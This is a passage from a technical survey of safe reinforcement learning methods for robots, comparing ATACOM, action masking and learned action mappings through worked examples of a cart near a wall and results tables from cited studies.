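the system approaches a region where ‖c‖ is at most r. No constraint is then violated by more than r. For the velocity-controlled cart, M = 1, so a disturbance of up to 0.05 m/s and λ = 5 per second give r = 1 cm. A designer can allow for this by moving the limit 1 cm inwards. A larger λ makes r smaller, but it also calls for faster corrections, which the motors must be able to deliver. Tests with deliberately wrong models and with fast obstacles come later, together with the difficult question of how to find constraints that respect a machine's limits.

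### Many robots, each with its own surface

Guo and colleagues tested how well the guarantee holds among many robots. Each robot has its own ATACOM controller, which constrains its distance to the three nearest robots or obstacles, with an allowance for braking. The drift term for each robot includes the motion of the other robots. A learned policy sets short-range targets for the controllers every eight time steps, but the controllers themselves are not learned.

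If every robot satisfies the theorem's assumptions and observes its neighbours' positions and velocities, all the robots stay safe. In six simulated environments, Guo and colleagues compared their full system with a simple controller that steers straight for the goal, with and without ATACOM. The table shows the percentage of robots that stayed safe for a whole run and, in brackets, the percentage that also reached their goals.

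| Task | Simple controller | Simple controller with ATACOM | Learned targets with ATACOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out over several goals | 32.2 (32.2) | 97.6 (49.2) | 99.8 (87.3) |
| Reaching assigned goals | 62.4 (59.9) | 98.8 (71.0) | 99.7 (71.9) |
| Steering like a bicycle | 61.0 (59.2) | 97.2 (54.7) | 98.6 (64.7) |
| Flying simplified drones | 74.4 (40.0) | 99.6 (42.9) | 99.8 (93.7) |

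ATACOM accounts for most of the improvement in safety, and the learned targets account for most of the improvement in reaching the goals. The safety rate stayed high from the beginning of training, when competing methods that learn to be safe were still causing many collisions. Policies trained with three robots kept nearly all robots safe in tests with up to 21 robots or obstacles.

However, the learned targets also improved safety by up to 2.9 percentage points across the six environments. If the theorem's assumptions had held throughout, the choice of targets could not have affected safety. Guo and colleagues give four reasons for the remaining violations, which affected fewer than 2% of robots. The controllers act at discrete time steps, and each robot ignores everything beyond its three nearest neighbours, observes those neighbours imperfectly, and sometimes reaches more limits at once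 than it has control inputs.

### How strongly to reshape the actions

The function α determines how far from a limit the mapping begins to shrink actions. Liu and colleagues compare the linear version, α(μ) = βμ, with an exponential one, α(μ) = e^(βμ) − 1. For the velocity-controlled cart, a request for 1 m/s becomes α/√(1 + α²), which gives these speeds in m/s:

| Slack function | 5 m from the wall | 1 m | 0.1 m |
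|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, β = 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Linear, β = 1 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Linear, β = 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Exponential, β = 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A larger β leaves the agent more freedom, but the mapping changes more sharply near the wall, so the controller has to update more often. If the cart holds each speed for 0.1 s, the linear version with β = 10 never takes it through the wall. With β = 20, a request for full speed 5 cm from the wall produces 0.71 m/s, and the cart travels 7 cm before the next update, which takes it through the wall.

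Liu and colleagues tested both functions in a two-dimensional simulation, where a robot had to reach a target on the other side of a round obstacle without leaving the area. They used β values of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, updated the controller 100 times a second, and ran each setting with 25 random seeds. The robot learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method with a randomised policy. It never hit the obstacle during training, and it reached the target in time in every setting except the linear version with β = 0.3, which made it too slow. It performed better in settings that reshaped its actions less.

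This is good evidence that β affects performance without affecting safety when the model is exact and the updates are frequent. The designer therefore has another parameter to tune, and its best value depends on the update rate and the units of each constraint.

### Does ATACOM really avoid optimisation?

Liu and colleagues say that ATACOM does not require solving a constrained optimisation problem. Strictly speaking, it does solve one, as their own comparison with control barrier functions shows. The drift term is the solution of

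minimise ‖(b, w)‖² subject to ψ + J(b, w) = 0.

Finding the rotation Q is also an optimisation problem. Both problems have closed-form solutions, which a program can compute by decomposing a matrix. When J has full rank, for example, J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹. ATACOM therefore needs no iterative solver, so the claim is correct in practice.

Solving a QP with several inequality constraints usually takes iteration to find which ones affect the solution. Slack variables avoid this search by turning every inequality into an equation. The matrix J always has a row for each constraint, and a column for each control input and each constraint. For an air hockey robot with 21 constraints and seven joints, it has 21 rows and 28 columns.

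Unlike a QP, which can include the motors' limits as constraints, the pseudoinverse ignores them and may produce a command that the machine cannot execute. If no action satisfies all the constraints, the QP has no solution. ATACOM still returns a least-squares compromise, which keeps the machine under control but may violate a constraint.

The two methods also treat safe proposals differently. With κ = 1, a CBF filter allows the velocity-controlled cart any speed up to 1 m/s at 1 m from the wall, so it leaves a proposal of 0.5 m/s unchanged. ATACOM with β = 1 reduces it to 0.35 m/s. At 0.1 m, the filter turns every proposal from 0.1 to 1 m/s into 0.1 m/s, so the slope of its output with respect to the proposal is zero over that range. ATACOM's slope is 0.1, which is small, but the agent can still use it to determine which way to change its action. ATACOM's gradient comes directly from the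 matrix B, so there is no need to differentiate through a solver.

Avoiding an optimisation at every step can save a lot of time. Guo and colleagues replaced their ATACOM controllers with a CBF filter that solved a QP at every time step, and kept all other training settings the same. On one graphics processor, training ran at about 0.4 iterations per second with the filter and 5.9 with ATACOM. They estimate that the full 200,000 iterations would take 136.8 hours with the filter and 9.4 hours with ATACOM. However, Liu and colleagues found the overall saving marginal in a quadrotor experiment, where the learning algorithm itself took most of the time.

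Matrix decomposition can also become a bottleneck. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (Magliano, 2025) timed several ways of solving ATACOM's linear systems for many simulated robots at once. The time grew in proportion to the number of robots, which suggests that the computer was not solving the systems fully in parallel.

### Letting the robot back away

The cart's factor of 0.10 at 0.1 m from the wall also slows the cart when it moves away, which doesn't make it safer. If the agent requests −1 m/s to back away, it gets −0.10 m/s. With β = 1, the cart needs about 2.5 s of full retreat to get from 0.1 m to 1 m from the wall, compared with 0.9 s without ATACOM. Starting from 1 cm, it needs 4.8 s instead of 1 s.

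This can prevent a walking robot from learning at all. Magliano trained a simulated four-legged Unitree A1 with a constraint that kept its body at least 5 cm above the ground. The robot normally walks at a height of about 22 cm, so the constraint should have affected it only when it fell. With the original ATACOM, the robot practically rested on the constraint throughout training. Its body stayed at or just below the limit, and almost 70% of its violations were smaller than 2 cm.

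Magliano argues that the constraint gave the robot an easy way to avoid falling, which would have ended the run. The robot had to stand up before it could learn to walk, but the mapping shrank every upward movement near the limit. When Magliano changed the mapping so that it no longer shrank these movements, the robot learned to walk about as well as one trained without the constraint. Both versions used five random seeds.

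This change is the basis of ATACOM-DC (directional constraints), which Magliano, Liu and colleagues developed in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026). After accounting for the drift, the algorithm computes J_k G a to check how the agent's action would change each constraint. A positive entry means that the action moves the system towards that limit, and ATACOM reshapes the action as usual. If the entry is negative, the algorithm switches that constraint off for this step by replacing its α(μ) with a large number.

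With 100 as the large number, the cart's retreat at 0.1 m becomes −0.99995 m/s. The next table compares how three methods handle four requests at this distance, with κ = 1 for the CBF filter and β = 1 for both versions of ATACOM. All speeds are in m/s.

| Request | CBF filter | ATACOM | ATACOM-DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
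| −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.10 | −1.0 |

Magliano and colleagues argue that ATACOM-DC keeps the original guarantee if the model and the constraints are exact, because it changes only how actions that are already safe are treated. They assume that the controller can compensate for the drift and that the directions in B do not reverse the agent's actions. The argument is convincing for a single constraint.

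With several constraints, the algorithm can allow an unsafe action at a sharp corner. For example, a robot might be in the 45° corner between a wall straight ahead and a second wall that slants across its path to the left. The robot is close to the first wall and requests 1 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s to the left. This motion would take it away from the slanting wall, so the algorithm switches that constraint off. The mapping then removes nearly all of the forward motion because of the first wall. The remaining motion to the left takes the robot into the slanting wall, even though B has not reversed either part of the action. Checking the constraints again after the reshaping would catch this case. Corners of 90° or more don't cause the problem.

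Magliano and colleagues tested ATACOM-DC on tasks with many constraints, but only in simulation. Using SAC with 15 random seeds per experiment, they trained a seven-joint KUKA arm to play air hockey, a three-joint arm to play a flat version of the game, and a quadrotor to follow a moving target around a pillar. ATACOM-DC learned faster than the original on every task and generally performed better by the end. The difference was particularly clear for the KUKA arm, which hit the puck faster and scored more often. Plain SAC without constraints could not learn the KUKA task.

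Both versions had close to zero violations. In the first epochs, ATACOM-DC caused more than the original because it allows larger movements while the policy is still poor. Later it generally caused fewer or about as many, which Magliano and colleagues attribute to the agent learning to leave the areas near the limits. The KUKA arm's faster movements also caused some small violations, because the model did not include the motor torques or the low-level controller that tracks the requested speeds.

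The averages understate how serious the early violations are for learning on a real robot, because the policy is least predictable in the first epochs. A smaller β gives a wider margin. In tests on the flat air hockey game and the quadrotor, with five seeds per value of β, ATACOM-DC kept its performance with wider margins and offered a better trade-off between performance and safety than the original version. A designer can therefore choose a smaller β without trapping the robot near its limits.

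## How can unsafe actions be masked out of a continuous range?

ATACOM uses formulas for the constraints to reshape the agent's actions. In action masking, a program instead computes the set of actions that are safe in the current state, and the agent may choose only from that set.

### Crossing actions off a list

Masking is simplest when the agent has a short list of actions. Suppose the velocity-controlled cart can choose only among −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s, and an untrained policy gives each speed a probability of 20%. At 9.95 m, 1 m/s is unsafe. The mask sets its probability to zero and divides the other four by their sum, 0.8, so each rises to 25%. In general, a safe action a gets the probability

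π(a|s) / (sum of π over all safe actions in s),

and an unsafe action gets zero. Krasowski and colleagues call masking preemptive because it takes effect before the agent chooses, whereas replacement and projection change a choice the agent has already made. The preemptive form of shielding works this way.

A policy network for discrete actions outputs a score for each action, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) describes the usual mask, which replaces each forbidden action's score with about −10⁸. The action's probability and the gradient for its original score are then practically zero, so the agent learns nothing about the forbidden action from that step. According to *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026), theoretical work by Huang and Ontañón shows that policy-gradient methods still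 converge with such a mask.

With masking, a Q-learning agent takes the highest-valued safe action and considers only safe actions when it estimates the value of the next state. A masked cart therefore ignores the exaggerated value for 1 m/s that misled the projected cart.

Huang and Ontañón also compared masking with penalties in a real-time strategy game, on maps of up to 24 × 24 cells. Masking made training more efficient and scaled better as the number of actions grew. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* offers a reason: whether an action is allowed is fixed, but a penalty mixes that information into a noisy reward, so the agent has to recover it by trial and error.

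A mask can take a lot of computation to produce. The same paper gives the example of civil engineering, where each action refines a design and checking one refinement may take extensive simulation. A mask can also rule out every action. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing system that switches to adaptive cruise control when no safe action remains, so it still needs a backup policy.

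### Why a range needs more than a list

No program can check every speed between −1 and 1 m/s individually. A policy for continuous actions usually outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws its action, so there is no list of scores to edit. Dividing the range into a list of values is possible but crude. The cart with five speeds cannot drive at 0.2 m/s, and an arm with seven joints and 11 values per joint has more than 19 million possible actions.

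Krasowski and colleagues proposed the first mask for continuous actions, which rescales each component of the action from its full range to its safe range. Their version requires the two ranges to have the same centre. The cart's full range of speeds is −1 to 1 m/s, but at 9.95 m its safe range is −1 to 0.5 m/s. The designer would have to cut the safe range to −0.5 to 0.5 m/s, which would limit the cart to retreating at half its full speed.

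Separate ranges also describe some machines' safe actions badly. A quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane has two thrusts, whose sum lifts it and whose difference turns it. The safe thrust on one side therefore depends on the thrust on the other. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) tried to describe this quadrotor's safe actions with two separate ranges, but their program often found no solution. They developed three masks for more general convex sets and trained policies with them using PPO.

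### Shrinking requests towards a centre

The ray mask draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the requested action a, and shrinks the request along this line:

executed action = c + (λ_safe / λ_all)(a − c).

Here λ_safe is the distance from c to the edge of the safe set in the direction of a, and λ_all is the distance from c to the edge of the full range in the same direction. The mapping moves a requested action at the edge of the full range to the edge of the safe set, and scales the distance from c of other actions in that direction proportionally.

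For the cart at 9.95 m, the centre of the safe range is −0.25 m/s. Towards the wall, the safe range ends 0.75 m/s from the centre and the full range ends 1.25 m/s from it, so the mask multiplies a request's distance from the centre by 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. A request for 0.8 m/s is 1.05 m/s from the centre and becomes −0.25 + 0.6 × 1.05 = 0.38 m/s, while a request for 1 m/s becomes 0.5 m/s. Away from the wall, both ranges end at the same speed, so the mask leaves requests below −0.25 m/s unchanged.

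A request for 0 becomes −0.10 m/s, so the cart backs away instead of standing still. The policy has to learn to request about 0.17 m/s to stand still here, but 0 at 9.9 m or less, where the whole range is safe and the mask changes nothing.

PPO and similar algorithms need the score function, ∇ log π(a|s). This gradient is taken with respect to the policy's parameters and gives the direction in which to change them to make action a more likely. The ray mask squeezes the cart's requests above −0.25 into 60% of their original range, which multiplies their probability density by 1/0.6 and so adds 0.51 to its logarithm. This amount depends on the state and the safe set but not on the policy's parameters, so its gradient is zero and the score function stays the same. Stolz and colleagues prove this for convex safe sets in general. PPO can therefore store the requested action with the resulting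 reward, and it makes no difference whether the mask counts as part of the policy or the environment.

With a deterministic actor, the critic's slope has to pass through the mask. For the cart, the mask multiplies it by 0.6, whereas projection multiplies it by zero for any request above 0.5. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf et al., 2025) studies this for algorithms that also differentiate through the simulator. It proves that, wherever the ray mask is differentiable and the request is not at the centre, every small change in the request changes the executed action. When projection is applied to an unsafe request, small changes in at least one direction have no effect on the executed action. The ray mask's slope can still be small. If the safe set and the full range are balls with the same centre, the slope along the ray is the safe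 set's radius divided by the full range's radius.

The disadvantage is that the ray mask also changes safe requests, such as 0 in the cart's case. Walter and colleagues reduce this with a hyperbolic version, which places the executed action at a distance of

λ_safe × tanh(λ_a/λ_safe) / tanh(λ_all/λ_safe)

from the centre, where λ_a is the distance of the request. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1, so the mask barely moves requests near the centre and pushes unsafe ones close to the safe edge. The table compares these methods for the cart at 9.95 m, together with the generator mask, which the next part explains. All speeds are in m/s.

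| Request | Projection | Ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.25 |
| −0.6 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.68 | −0.70 |

For most requests, the hyperbolic mask stays closer to projection than the ordinary ray mask does, but it also has more of projection's weakness. Its average slope between requests of 0.8 and 1.0 is about 0.18, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary mask. It also changes a request of −0.6, which the ordinary mask leaves unchanged.

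The centre doesn't have to be the middle of the safe set. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a ray mask on robot arms whose actions are small changes in the joint angles, and it shrinks each action towards zero movement. The arm therefore stands still only if the policy outputs zero movement. With the same centre, the mask for the cart at 9.95 m would turn 0.8 m/s into 0.4 m/s and leave 0 unchanged. Centring on zero works only if the zero action is safe. The cart controlled by acceleration, at 9.5 m and 1.8 m/s, has to brake at between about 1.78 and 4 m/s², so an acceleration of zero lies outside its safe set.

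X-Safe's ray mask changed actions in 54% of time steps in a simulated pick-and-place task, compared with 22.5% for an existing safeguard that intervened only when the planned actions would lead to a collision. Beaudin and colleagues point out that the mask works as a kind of look-ahead, because the arm slows down as the free space in front of it shrinks.

### Letting the agent choose coordinates inside the safe set

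The generator mask needs a safe set in the form of a zonotope. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of arrows called generators, which form the columns of a matrix G. To reach any of its points, start at c and move along each generator by some fraction of its length, forwards or backwards:

a = c + Gβ, with every entry of β between −1 and 1.

In a plane, a zonotope with two perpendicular generators is a rectangle, and adding a third, slanted generator makes it a hexagon. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so if the safe set is a triangle, the mask has to exclude some safe actions.

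With the generator mask, the network outputs β instead of an action, and the formula turns β into a safe action. The cart's safe range is centred at −0.25 and has a single generator of length 0.75, so an output of 0.8 gives −0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.35 m/s.

The two masks differ more when the robot can move in two dimensions. Suppose it is 0.05 m from the same wall and requests 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s along it, with a limit of 1 m/s in each direction. The ray mask shrinks the whole request, so the robot moves at 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it. If the generators point in these two directions, the generator mask can rescale each part separately and keep the 0.5 m/s along the wall. ATACOM also leaves motion along a wall unchanged. Stolz and colleagues say that both masks reduce to the earlier rescaling when the safe set is a box, but for the ray mask this is true only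 if the safe box has the same centre and proportions as the full one.

If β follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the action follows a normal distribution with mean Gμ + c and covariance GΣGᵀ. The score function with respect to μ is then

Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(a − c − Gμ),

and a similar but longer formula gives the part for Σ. If G is square and invertible, both reduce to the ordinary score function. Otherwise G usually has more columns than the action has components, and several values of β lead to the same action. The network also needs one output for each generator, and their number has to stay the same in every state. For a simulated walker with six motors, Stolz and colleagues used 36 generators to approximate a ball, so the policy had to choose 36 numbers to control six.

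Apart from this overlap between values of β, both masks turn different requests into different actions, except in two cases. First, a normal distribution has no limits, so a program has to clip requests to the full range before it applies either mask. If the cart's policy has a mean of 0.8 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, about 16% of its requests exceed 1 m/s, and all of these become 0.5 m/s. With projection, about 93% of all requests become 0.5 m/s. Second, some states have only one safe action. At 9.5 m and 2 m/s, the accelerating cart's only safe action is to brake fully, so every mask turns every request into full braking.

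### Cutting off part of the distribution

The distributional mask is the closest relative of the discrete one. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest:

π_masked(a|s) = π(a|s) / Z for safe a, where Z = ∫ π(a|s) da over the safe set.

This keeps the relative probabilities of safe actions unchanged. For the cart's policy, with a mean of 0.8 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, Z is about 0.067. The mask discards the other 93% of the distribution and draws only from the tail below 0.5 m/s, where the average speed is 0.41 m/s.

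In several dimensions there is generally no formula for drawing from such a truncated distribution, so Stolz and colleagues use a random walk called hit-and-run. It starts at a point in the safe set and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random direction.
2. It finds where a line in this direction meets the edges of the safe set.
3. It draws a new point on the line between the edges, according to the policy's density there.

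With N action components, the method takes N³ steps before it accepts a point as the agent's action, which is 8 steps for two components and 216 for six.

The score function is now

∇ log π(a|s) − ∇ log Z.

Because Z depends on the policy's parameters, the second term is not zero. Stolz and colleagues could not compute its gradient for zonotopes, so they left it out. They suspected this was why the distributional mask learned slightly worse in their tests.

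In the cart example, omitting the second term can move the mean in the wrong direction. Without that term, the score function of a normal distribution with respect to its mean μ is (a − μ)/σ², where the standard deviation σ is fixed. With μ = 0.8, this is negative for every safe speed. If the agent tries 0.45 m/s and does better than expected, the approximate gradient lowers the mean, which makes such speeds less likely. The correct score function is (a − 0.41)/σ², where 0.41 is the mean of the truncated distribution. This is positive at 0.45 m/s, so the correct gradient raises μ.

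Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, restore the missing term. If the safe set is a box and the policy draws each component independently, Z is a product of one-dimensional probabilities with a known formula. For other convex sets, they estimate Z from the largest box inside the set, the smallest box containing it, or a weighted combination of the two. In simulated navigation around obstacles, agents that used these estimates learned the tasks, while agents that ignored Z struggled or failed to learn. The evidence was less clear for a quadrotor trained with PPO, where ignoring Z worked slightly better for one type of safe set.

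The outer box gave the least accurate estimates of Z for sets with more than two dimensions, but it often led to the best policies. According to the paper, a small safe set makes Z tiny and the calculation numerically unstable, so an estimate that is somewhat too large helps.

The 2025 paper also speeds up the sampling. The program first draws from the original distribution and keeps the first safe action. If 100 draws produce none, it switches to hit-and-run. The cart's policy needs about 15 draws on average, but a policy concentrated further from the safe range could need millions.

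To use the mask, SAC also has to differentiate the sampled action with respect to the policy's parameters. Stolz and colleagues write the action as a = μ + Lε, where L describes the spread and ε is a random vector restricted so that a is safe. The restriction on ε changes with μ, so differentiating the formula with ε held fixed gives a biased gradient. If the cart's mean rises by 0.1 m/s, the average executed speed rises by only about 0.015 m/s, but this gradient implies a rise of 0.1 m/s. Another sampling formula in the same paper avoids this problem for boxes.

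### Where an optimisation remains

A mask removes the search for the nearest safe action, but the ray mask still needs the distance from the centre of the safe set to its edge. If the set is a zonotope with centre c, finding this distance means solving a linear programme for the largest α for which c + αd is still in the zonotope, where d is the direction from c towards the requested action. The generator mask needs only a matrix multiplication.

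Stolz and colleagues measured how long training took on the same machine. The table gives the mean time per run in hours.

| Task | No mask | Generator mask | Ray mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot with one obstacle | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.62 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 1.05 | 2.53 | 3.14 | 4.08 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 0.49 | 1.53 | 2.03 | 3.13 |
| Walker with six motors | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.96 | about 60 |

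In the first three tasks, most of the extra time went into computing a new safe set at every step. The walker had a fixed limit on its combined motor output, so the extra time in its row comes from the masks themselves. Hit-and-run made training about 170 times slower.

If the safe set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the program has it as a list of linear inequalities, the ray mask needs no solver. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, use this for a closely related map. Measure everything from a point inside the set, so that the inequalities read Fᵢ·w ≤ gᵢ with every gᵢ positive. A request v then lies

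max over i of (Fᵢ·v / gᵢ)

times as far out as the edge in its direction. From the cart's centre, the inequalities are w ≤ 0.75 and −w ≤ 0.75. A request for 0.8 m/s has v = 1.05, and the ratios are 1.4 and −1.4. The request is 1.4 times as far out as the safe edge, so the edge is at 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. A thousand inequalities take a thousand divisions, with no search.

The method still needs a point strictly inside the safe set in every state. In their work on regulating a power grid's frequency, Tabas and Zhang get this point from a linear controller already known to keep the grid safe. The neural network then chooses how far to depart from that controller's action, and in which direction. This avoids an optimisation at every step but relies on a known safe policy.

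Finding a centre is harder if the designer has only constraints on the next state. Walter and colleagues describe two ways of doing it. One fits the largest possible zonotope inside the safe set, which requires solving a conic programme, a more general and usually slower problem than a QP. The other projects the unsafe request onto the safe set, continues in the same direction to the far edge, and takes the midpoint. This takes one QP, the same as ordinary projection, and the ray mask then adds its linear programme. In this case, masking requires more optimisation than the projection it replaces, so it doesn't save computing time, but it may still be worthwhile for the better gradients.

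Beaudin and colleagues describe the safe set as a polytope, defined by linear inequalities. Finding its edge takes little computation, but they have to build a new polytope for every action by testing sampled arm positions for collisions. If a polytope does not pass a statistical check in time, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the middle of the free space. In the simulated task, this controller took over in about 4% of time steps. When they replaced it with one that only stopped the arm, the arm got stuck near obstacles. X-Safe therefore uses both masking and a backup policy.

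### Safe sets with gaps

An obstacle ahead, such as a pillar that a robot can pass on either side, often splits the safe actions into separate ranges. The midpoint between those ranges may steer the robot into the obstacle, so moving requested actions towards it would be dangerous.

For the ray mask, Walter and colleagues require the set of allowed actions to be star-shaped, which is a weaker condition than convexity. A set is star-shaped if the straight line from the centre to any point in the set stays inside it. An L-shaped set meets this condition if the centre is near the corner, but a set made of two separate ranges never does.

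The designer can also let the agent choose the range, instead of giving up one side of the obstacle. Grams describes ConstraintNet, a network architecture that can produce a candidate action in each safe region and a score for each region. The agent then executes the action from the highest-scoring region. The thesis extends this idea and a related one to any number of ranges, which may change even when the agent's observation stays the same. In its obstacle-avoidance tests, masking a discrete list of actions was the only method that worked well for agents trained without obstacles. For agents trained with obstacles, the best method depended on the task.

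The distributional mask also works when the safe actions form separate ranges. Stolz and colleagues choose a range at random, in proportion to the probability that the original policy gives it, and then draw an action within that range. Suppose a robot can safely steer between 10° and 30° to either side of a pillar. If its policy has a mean of 5° to the right and a standard deviation of 15°, the robot passes on the right in 68% of cases and on the left in 32%. Because it tries both sides, it can learn which is better without anyone choosing for it.

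In more dimensions, boxes can approximate any ordinary safe set, but the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Hit-and-run sampling does not work for general non-convex sets. The remaining option is to draw repeatedly from the original policy and use a known safe action if too many draws are unsafe, which biases the learning. Stolz and colleagues have not tested unions of boxes in reinforcement learning. Their formula for the entropy of such a policy, which SAC needs, is also wrong because it adds the entropies of the boxes without weighting them by their probabilities. For a uniform policy on two ranges of length 2, the entropy is log 4, but the formula gives log 8.

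Separate regions also make it harder to prove that learning is efficient. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) explains that existing proofs assume a star-shaped safe set, and that without this assumption a complexity measure they use can become arbitrarily large. The paper proposes a two-phase algorithm for such cases, but the algorithm requires an additional assumption about the safe set, and the agent must still know a safe action at the start.

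## Can a learned mapping or resampling replace projection?

The ray and generator masks need a safe set with a convenient shape and edges that a program can compute. Sometimes a designer has only a test that checks one action at a time, and the actions that pass form a ring or several separate regions. The designer can then train a neural network to turn the agent's output into an action that should pass, or keep drawing actions until one does. Papers on these methods call an action feasible if it satisfies the constraints. Many constraints concern only the current action, so a feasible action can still lead to a crash.

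With a learned mapping, the agent picks a latent action, a point in a simple space such as the range from −1 to 1, and a trained function turns it into a real action. The generator mask works the same way but uses a formula instead of a trained function. For the velocity-controlled cart at 9.95 m, a good mapping would turn the latent actions −1, 0 and 1 into speeds of −1, −0.25 and 0.5 m/s. The agent could then explore the whole latent range safely. But if the function is slightly wrong and turns 1 into 0.52 m/s, the cart hits the wall.

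### Training a flow from constraint violations

A normalizing flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function, so different latent actions always lead to different real actions. It usually has many layers, each of which scales and shifts some components of its input by amounts that depend on the others. A program can calculate how probable each real action is. For example, if the flow squeezes a latent range of length 2 into a safe range of length 1.5, the probability density rises by a third.

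FlowPG trains its flow on examples of feasible actions, which can be hard to collect when the constraints are complicated. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do without such examples. Their method, CV-Flows, draws random states and latent actions, and adjusts the flow to reduce the average of

λ CV(s, a) − log |det J|.

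CV(s, a) is the total amount by which the resulting action a breaks the constraints, and λ is 1,000 in all the paper's experiments. The determinant of J measures how much the flow stretches the latent space at that point. The second term favours flows that spread their outputs over as much of the feasible set as possible. Without it, the flow could turn every latent action into a speed of zero, which is feasible but useless.

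Even a perfectly trained flow would produce a few infeasible actions, because this objective makes them very unlikely but not impossible. For the cart at 9.95 m, infeasible actions make up about 0.13% of the ideal distribution if CV is how far an action lies outside the safe range, in metres per second.

After training the flow, Brahmanage and colleagues keep it fixed and train a policy with SAC. The policy and the critic both work with latent actions, so no gradient has to pass through the flow or a projection. If the flow produces an infeasible action, the program projects it onto the feasible set before the robot moves. For constraints with a known formula, safety depends on this projection, and the flow only reduces how often it is needed.

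The tests used simulated robots from MuJoCo, a common physics simulator, with limits on the motors' torques or power. The table shows the percentage of training steps in which each method needed a projection, averaged over ten runs. The Frank–Wolfe method is the one from *Escaping from Zero Gradient*.

| Robot and constraint | SAC with projection | Frank–Wolfe method | FlowPG | CV-Flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
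| Two-joint arm, torques in a disc | 16.47 | 22.71 | 0.03 | 1.70 |
| Two-joint arm, torques in a ring | 97.03 | 95.50 | 24.79 | 0.01 |
| Hopper, limited power | 3.25 | 4.45 | 4.93 | 0.25 |
| Hopper, torques in a hollow ball | 77.72 | 74.89 | 32.29 | 2.18 |
| Half-cheetah, limited power | 46.66 | 9.73 | 61.10 | 5.04 |

CV-Flows needed the fewest projections on six of the eight tasks with such constraints, and its returns were comparable to those of the projection methods. It also ran about ten times as fast as those methods on the two non-convex tasks, where each projection takes a lot of computation. On the other tasks, its speed was similar to theirs.

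The final check is still needed after training, because the trained half-cheetah policies produced infeasible actions in 5.3% of steps. The rate also depends on the learning algorithm. During training on this task, it was 35% with DDPG, which has a deterministic actor, and 5% with SAC. A flow that is accurate for random latent actions can be much less accurate for those a policy tends to output.

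The flow can also miss feasible actions. Brahmanage and colleagues call the share of feasible actions it can produce its recall. They report that CV-Flows beat a flow trained on feasible examples in accuracy and in a score that combines accuracy with recall, but they don't claim better recall. In the ring task, some error is unavoidable because a continuous, invertible function can't turn a disc into a complete ring. It has to leave a cut in the ring or fill part of the hole. Only 0.01% of actions were infeasible, so the flow probably left a cut containing feasible actions that the agent can't choose.

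### Learning what is feasible before learning the task

Action Mapping also trains the mapping first, but it needs only a yes-or-no test of each action, whereas CV-Flows needs to know how far an action breaks the constraints. Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, call this test a feasibility model. Ideally, an action passes only if it is in the safe action set, which means that every possible next state satisfies the constraints and some policy can avoid all later violations.

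In each training step, the program generates random states. For each state, it draws 1,024 latent points, maps them to actions and adds a little noise. It then runs the test on these actions and estimates how densely they cover each part of the action space. It adjusts the network so that its outputs cover the feasible actions evenly and avoid the rest. The machine does not have to move during any of this. A second network, the objective policy, then learns the task with PPO or SAC by choosing latent points.

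The mapping helps when an obstacle splits the feasible actions into separate regions. A normally distributed policy has a single peak, but the mapping can send half of that peak to the left of a pillar and half to the right. The objective policy tried both regions this way early in training and usually settled on one later. However, a continuous mapping that reaches both regions must also produce some actions between them, which steer into the pillar. Theile and colleagues therefore expect some infeasible outputs whenever the regions are separate, and say the method gives no strict safety guarantee.

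Action Mapping was tested on two simulated tasks, with three training runs per method. In the first, an arm with seven joints had to reach a target among up to 20 obstacles. The simulation ignored inertia, so the arm, like the velocity-controlled cart, could always stand still, and checking one step ahead was enough. Action Mapping learned faster than PPO alone and caused fewer violations than projection. A version that also replaced every infeasible output with no movement had no violations and performed best of all the methods. Its guarantee comes entirely from the replacement.

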